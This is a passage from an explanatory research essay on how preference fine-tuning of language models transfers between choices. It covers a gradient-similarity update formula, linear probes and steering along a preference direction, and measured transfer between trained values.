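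If each policy has a similarity of 1 with itself and the two training policies have a similarity of 0.1 with each other, the margin on the training question rises by 0.9. The margin on the unseen pair rises by two thirds as much, or 0.6. Real training steps are much smaller, but there are many of them. If each step had a thousandth of this effect, training on a thousand similar questions would raise the unseen pair's margin by about 0.6.

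### Which similarities matter

Adding the same amount to all four similarities doesn't change the result, because two of them are added and two are subtracted. One of the new outcomes therefore has to be more similar than the other to the outcome that training favors. General resemblance between the new outcomes and the training outcomes isn't enough.

This could explain why training on questions that divide the parties might not help with questions that don't. Suppose free insulin and a public health insurance plan both have a similarity of 0.4 with the carbon tax and 0.1 with the tax cut. The sum in brackets is 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0. Both scores rise by the same amount, so the choice between them doesn't change.

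Training can also move a choice in the wrong direction. The gradient for the heat pump subsidy might be more similar to the corporate tax cut's than to the carbon tax's, since the subsidy and the tax cut both give money to companies. If the subsidy's similarities were 0.2 with the carbon tax and 0.5 with the tax cut, and the vouchers had 0.1 with each, the subsidy's margin over the vouchers would fall by 0.15. The model would then pick the subsidy only 46% of the time, although an assembly that prefers the carbon tax may well want the subsidy too.

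For the text-blind baseline, k is 1 for an outcome with itself and 0 for any two different outcomes. The sum in brackets is therefore 2 for the training pair, 1 for a pair that shares only its favored outcome with the training pair, and 0 when both outcomes are new. In the factor model, k is the dot product of two outcomes' features, and it is almost as high for near-duplicates as for an outcome with itself.

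The derivation leaves out the model's shift toward one answer letter. If the carbon tax is Option A, the training step also makes the model more likely to answer "A" in general, so it chooses the subsidy more often when that is Option A too. Averaging the test results over both option orders removes this effect.

### When the formula holds

The formula is the two-option case of a general result by Ren and Sutherland (2024). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses that result to study how training on one prompt affects the answer to another. The general result has an error term that grows with the square of the step size, and it applies directly only to the first token of an answer, because each later token also depends on the ones before it. A forced choice has a one-letter answer, so this restriction doesn't matter unless the model writes out its reasoning first.

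The similarities depend on the model's parameters, so they can change during training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) shows that they stay nearly fixed if the network is wide enough, the starting parameters are suitable and the step size is small. Language models don't meet these conditions exactly, but *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the overall pattern of similarities stays very stable during fine-tuning, even though the similarities change. If they all grow or shrink in proportion, training speeds up or slows down, but its relative effects on different choices stay the same. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also finds the similarities relatively stable in an example with handwritten digits.

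*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that fixed similarities often describe fine-tuning well when the task is framed as predicting a missing word. A forced choice has a similar form, so this finding gives some support for describing forced choices with fixed similarities too. However, the study mainly covered fine-tuning on small datasets, sometimes only a couple of dozen examples, whereas the assembly experiment used 10,196 questions. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that earlier work assumed fine-tuned models stay close to this approximation but did not measure how close.

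Most developers use Adam or a variant of it, which rescales the step for each parameter, so the similarities have to include that rescaling. Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to cover this. The formula also leaves out Mazeika and colleagues' penalty on changed hidden states, which contributes to every step.

### A direction that predicts choices

Gradients could be similar across very different subjects if the model used a shared internal estimate of how much it favors each option. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such an estimate in two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B.

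The options were tasks, such as solving a math problem or writing a short story, rather than states of the world. The group used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to each model's choices between pairs of tasks. The pool of 6,000 tasks came from five public sources, including real conversations with ChatGPT and harmful requests.

The researchers then gave the model each task alone and recorded its hidden state near the end of the prompt. For Gemma, this is a list of 5,376 numbers. A linear probe predicts the task's utility from a weighted sum of these numbers:

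predicted utility = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The group fitted w and b on 4,000 tasks, with a penalty on large weights, used another 1,000 to set the strength of that penalty, and tested the probe on the last 1,000. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, which the group calls the preference vector.

The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of unseen tasks at 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen. When the group left whole topics out of the fitting, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. These two figures pool the topics, so part of each reflects differences in average utility between topics, and the probe may be worse at ranking tasks within one topic.

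A probe could do well based on the subject of a task alone, without capturing the model's evaluation of it. The group therefore fitted the same kind of probe to embeddings from a separate 8-billion-parameter text-encoding model. The probes on the models' own hidden states did better, and by a wider margin when topics were withheld.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, reports a similar comparison with a much smaller text encoder. On withheld topics, the correlation was 0.82 for Gemma, 0.63 for Gemma before it was trained as an assistant, and 0.35 for the text encoder. Squaring these correlations shows that the probes account for 67%, 40% and 12% of the variation. Much of the relevant information is therefore present before the model is trained as an assistant, but that training makes it easier for a probe to read.

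The preference vector also tracks changes in the model's preferences. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated something, such as cheese, changes in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices on related tasks. When a prompt gave the model an "evil" character, its utilities correlated at −0.146 with the ordinary assistant's. The probe fitted to the ordinary assistant still predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.243, so it wasn't just reproducing the assistant's ranking.

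The group used steering to test whether the preference vector affects Gemma's choices. They added the vector to the model's hidden states at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. Going from strong steering against a task to strong steering toward it raised the chance that Gemma picked it from about 1% to about 99%. The added vector was only 6% as long as a typical hidden state, and a random direction of the same length had no effect. The earlier report had found a shift of only about 17 percentage points. Much of the difference is probably due to the later study intervening at an earlier layer, where steering works best.

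### Predicting preferences and changing them

Neither the probe nor the steering result shows that training on some topics changes a model's preferences on others. The probe predicts preferences the model already has on a new topic, and in the steering experiment the researchers shifted both tasks in the pair directly. To test transfer, they would have to shift only the carbon tax and check whether the model's score for the heat pump subsidy also changed.

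Other results in Gilg and colleagues' study also give reason to doubt that fine-tuning simply adjusts the preference vector. The probe was slightly more accurate on Qwen than on Gemma, but steering along its direction barely worked on Qwen. The difference between steering for and against a task was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, though the Qwen test used only ten pairs. Steering had a large effect on Gemma, but the model can evidently make nearly all of its usual choices without this direction. Removing it from the hidden states left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, and removing a random direction changed more of them.

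The group also removed the first probe's direction, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this several times. Accuracy on unseen tasks from familiar topics hardly fell, but accuracy on withheld topics fell sharply after the first removal. Many directions can therefore predict preferences within familiar topics, but only one of those tested also worked on new topics. If fine-tuning acts on the other directions, it could match a target on familiar topics and have little effect elsewhere.

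In the most relevant experiment, the researchers changed Qwen's preferences by fine-tuning it on 1,485 examples, half of them from a sadistic character. The fine-tuned model picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs, and with a prompt describing the character, it ranked harmful topics highest and math lowest. A new probe fitted to this model predicted its utilities with a correlation of 0.71. The original probe's correlation with the same utilities was −0.10, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 for typical pairs of prompted characters.

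If fine-tuning had only moved tasks along the original direction, the original probe should have predicted the new preferences. Training must have worked at least partly in some other way. But the model's preferences still changed across many subjects, so a broad change doesn't require the original direction. (The prompt may have caused some of this change.)

This result comes from one extreme character in one model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model from the assembly experiment, a probe fitted to the ordinary assistant still worked on characters that other researchers had trained into the parameters. No one has reported whether a probe still works after training on assembly votes. A researcher could check by fitting a probe before training and testing it on the trained model's utilities for the 75 withheld outcomes.

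### Training a model to prefer one word

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) measured how far preference training moved a different internal direction in Qwen3-8B. They built this direction from 300 artificial conversations in which the model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 as feedback. In the first paragraph written after the model had discovered the rule, they took the average hidden state after the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule and subtracted the average before it. Moving the hidden states up this direction makes the model more confident that its answer is right and less likely to backtrack.

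The researchers then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick one preferred word, such as "grapefruit", over three or four others. For each test list, they put every word in turn into the model's answer and measured its position on the axis. The preferred word scored highest in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% after. Ten more copies were trained to avoid a word, and the share of trials in which that word scored lowest rose from 21.9% to 27.3%.

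The loss function doesn't include the axis, so these shifts show that training on choices can change a more general internal signal. But the shifts are small. If the axis determined which word the model picks, successful training should have ranked the preferred word highest in nearly every trial. The rise from 21% to 36.2% is only about a fifth of the way to 100%, so most of the change in choices probably comes from elsewhere in the model.

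The axis may not contribute to the choice. Jiang and colleagues found no similar rise when they measured the words in the user's message, where the model first reads the options. Steering a word up the axis there didn't make the model pick it more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is already doing, more than how desirable an option is. In contrast, steering the options in the prompt with Gemma's preference vector does control the choice.

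The effect carried over to new sentences containing the trained word but spread little to other words. In ordinary sentences, the trained word rose on the axis about 25 times as much as words without any trained preference. Those comparison words were the preferred words of the other 49 copies, so the experiment doesn't show whether a preference for grapefruit also raises oranges on the axis.

### Training one value at a time

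Liu, Bhatia and colleagues directly measured how training on one thing changes others in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's choices.

The group used four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning, it trained a separate copy of each model for each of the 66 values, using 5,000 example answers per value. For DPO, it found enough public preference data for 49 values and used 4,000 pairs for each. It then tested every copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

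An AI judge scored how well the actions fit each value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a is the average before training and a′ the average after it, the transfer score is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 scores 0.25 because training closed a quarter of the remaining gap to 1. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 scores −0.25.

Across the eight combinations of model and method, the score on the trained value, averaged over values, ranged from 0.26 to 0.42. For Qwen3-8B with DPO it was 0.33, and the other values moved by 0.18 on average, counting rises and falls alike. Without dividing by the remaining gap, the average changes were 0.17 for the trained value and 0.10 for the others. Each value appears in about 339 scenarios, so sampling noise could account for only about 0.03 of that 0.10. Training on one value therefore moved the others, on average, more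 than half as much as the trained value. In the worst case, another value lost 79% of its original score.

These figures measure only how much the scores changed. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues had no target for the 65 other values, so a large change could be welcome or harmful. The values are general ways of behaving, and one answer can easily express several of them. Training on choices between specific objects, such as a kayak and a horse, might affect other outcomes much less.

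Models trained by the same method showed similar patterns of transfer, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 between the transfer scores of any two models. The correlation between supervised fine-tuning and DPO was only 0.58 to 0.69. All four models received the same data within each method, so which values move together seems to depend more on the data and method than on the model. Testing transfer on a small model may therefore tell a developer something about a larger one, but only for the same kind of training.

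### Predicting which values move

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues also tried to predict the transfer scores before training. The simplest predictor compared embeddings of two values' descriptions. A better one compared embeddings of example answers that support or oppose each value. Others used the model's internals. For instance, the group computed a direction for each value by subtracting the average hidden state for opposing answers from the average for supporting answers, then measured how closely the directions of two values aligned.

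The similarity of descriptions correlated only 0.05 with the transfer scores, while the best methods based on hidden states reached 0.45. Example answers did much better than descriptions but significantly worse than hidden states. The comparison puts descriptions at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the group had already removed duplicate values and text similarity probably works best for near-duplicates. Even the best methods leave most of the variation in transfer scores unexplained.

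These methods could score at most about 0.89 because each gives a pair of values a single similarity, while the actual effect can differ by direction. For example, training on honesty might change respect for users more than training on respect for users changes honesty. The update formula does not have this asymmetry. With the same step size and error, a step on one pair moves a second pair exactly as much as a step on the second moves the first.

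The 0.89 figure is the correlation between the transfer scores and a version that averages the two directions. It overstates the symmetry because each average includes the original score, so even two unrelated directions would give about 0.71. A figure of 0.89 implies a correlation of only about 0.6 between the two directions. Differences in the training data for each value and in how much each value could improve could both cause this asymmetry, even if the formula described every individual step well.

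These results matter for dividing outcomes between training and testing, because the scores of two outcomes with very different texts may still change together during training. Categories based on descriptions can miss this. When Liu, Bhatia and colleagues grouped values by their hidden states, the groups matched the patterns of transfer better than two existing classifications of values did. Researchers could use such groups for leave-one-category-out tests, alongside categories that people find natural.

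The assembly data would allow a more direct test of the update formula. A researcher could compute the gradients of all 373 outcomes before training, add up the predicted effects of the training questions, and forecast how the model's choices between pairs of the 75 withheld outcomes will change. If these forecasts beat forecasts from text embeddings, the developer could use them to choose which outcomes to include in training. If the gradient forecasts failed even after a short run with small steps, the scores probably wouldn't fit the form s(x) − s(y), and a fitted utility for each outcome wouldn't reliably predict what training changes.
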